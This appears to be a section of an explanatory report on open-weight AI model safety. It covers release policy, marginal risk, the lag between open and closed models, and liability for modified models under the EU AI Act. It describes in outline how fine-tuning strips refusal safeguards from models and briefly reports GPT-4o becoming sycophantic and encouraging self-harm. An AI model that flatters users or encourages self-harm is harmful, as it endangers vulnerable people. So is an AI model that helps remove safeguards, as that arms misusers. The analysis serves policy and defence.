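In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then learned from outside testers that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, so it went back to the earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report had more than 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site.

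These controls are weaker when a provider lets customers fine-tune its model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, but the researchers removed its safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Screening the training data wasn't enough, because data that passed automatic moderation could also weaken refusal. Stanford HAI therefore advised policymakers to pay less attention to whether a model is open or closed and more to how people use it.

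That advice was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it understates one advantage of a closed model. Even if harmful training data gets through, the provider still runs the resulting model and can shut it down. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies might not stop a sophisticated attacker.

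### When to publish the weights

Some organisations would restrict release once a model becomes dangerous enough. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced systems, with some weights eventually available only to verified users for approved purposes. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a provider's controls absorb some of the risk. They sort models into three zones:

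- **Green:** The developer can publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm.
- **Yellow:** The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** The developer should suspend release.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together. Its example of staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. Thinking Machines, an American developer, has also delayed releasing some weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the company published the weights of its Inkling model but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing.

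A staged release gives the developer time to find and fix problems before the weights are public, and gives defenders time to prepare. It doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove afterward.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods because many people can inspect them and work on their safety. Research on safety training depends heavily on such access. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the internals of 13 chat models to find the refusal direction in them, and Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to its preference data only because its developers had published that data along with the weights.

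Users who want more protection than the developer provided can also add it with little training. A company could use a few hundred examples to teach a downloaded model to refuse requests that are dangerous in its industry, or to refuse in a language the developer neglected. Security teams can also adapt a model to look for flaws in their own systems without sending private data to a provider. The extra safeguards protect only the people who use the adapted copy and don't restrain someone who has downloaded the original.

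### Marginal risk and the shrinking gap

Another argument for release is that a new model may add little danger if similar models are already available. This added danger, called marginal risk, was central to the case for releasing gpt-oss-120b. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single model, because withholding something people can already get elsewhere achieves little.

How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified models with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. If the provider's protections work well, attackers get less than that from o3, and the comparison understates the risk added by an equally capable open model.

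Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new release raises some measure of risk by 5% over the one before, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. Both Wallace and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn about this. A developer can guard against it by also setting an absolute limit, which a model must not exceed even if its nearest competitor is almost as dangerous.

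How soon these decisions matter depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. It had shrunk since January 2025, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models that performed about as well as leading closed ones. In October, Maiwald and colleagues warned that, without better safeguards, open-weight models might keep spreading the potentially dangerous abilities of leading models a few months after those models come out.

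If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model, where the provider can monitor its use, could be available for download within a year. Open-weight developers would then have to decide whether to publish a model with that ability, and refusal training would give them little reason to think it was safe. Defenders have roughly the length of the gap to prepare. A developer that held back its model would lengthen the gap only if others with similar models did the same.

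### Who answers for a modified model

As Tse and colleagues explain, a company that alters a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" under the EU's AI Act framework if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Minor changes don't make a company a provider. Providers of open models with systemic risk have to evaluate the models, test them against attack, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

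It is hard to say how this rule applies to removing refusals. Removing them can leave a model's generality and capabilities almost unchanged, as it did with gpt-oss-120b, so the answer would depend mainly on whether the removal significantly changes the systemic risk. A significant change seems plausible for a model with dangerous knowledge and unlikely for one without it. The amount of training is a poor guide, since a very small run can remove a safeguard from a very capable model.

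The rule also does little against someone who uploads a modified model anonymously. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and state which uses they prohibit. But people who upload modified versions of a model don't reliably keep its original restrictions. Hosting sites can remove versions that break their rules, but have trouble finding them among so many models. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified model to its original by hiding a mark in the weights or comparing the weights of different models. Someone determined enough can defeat these methods, but Tse and colleagues expect them to make anonymous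 misuse harder.
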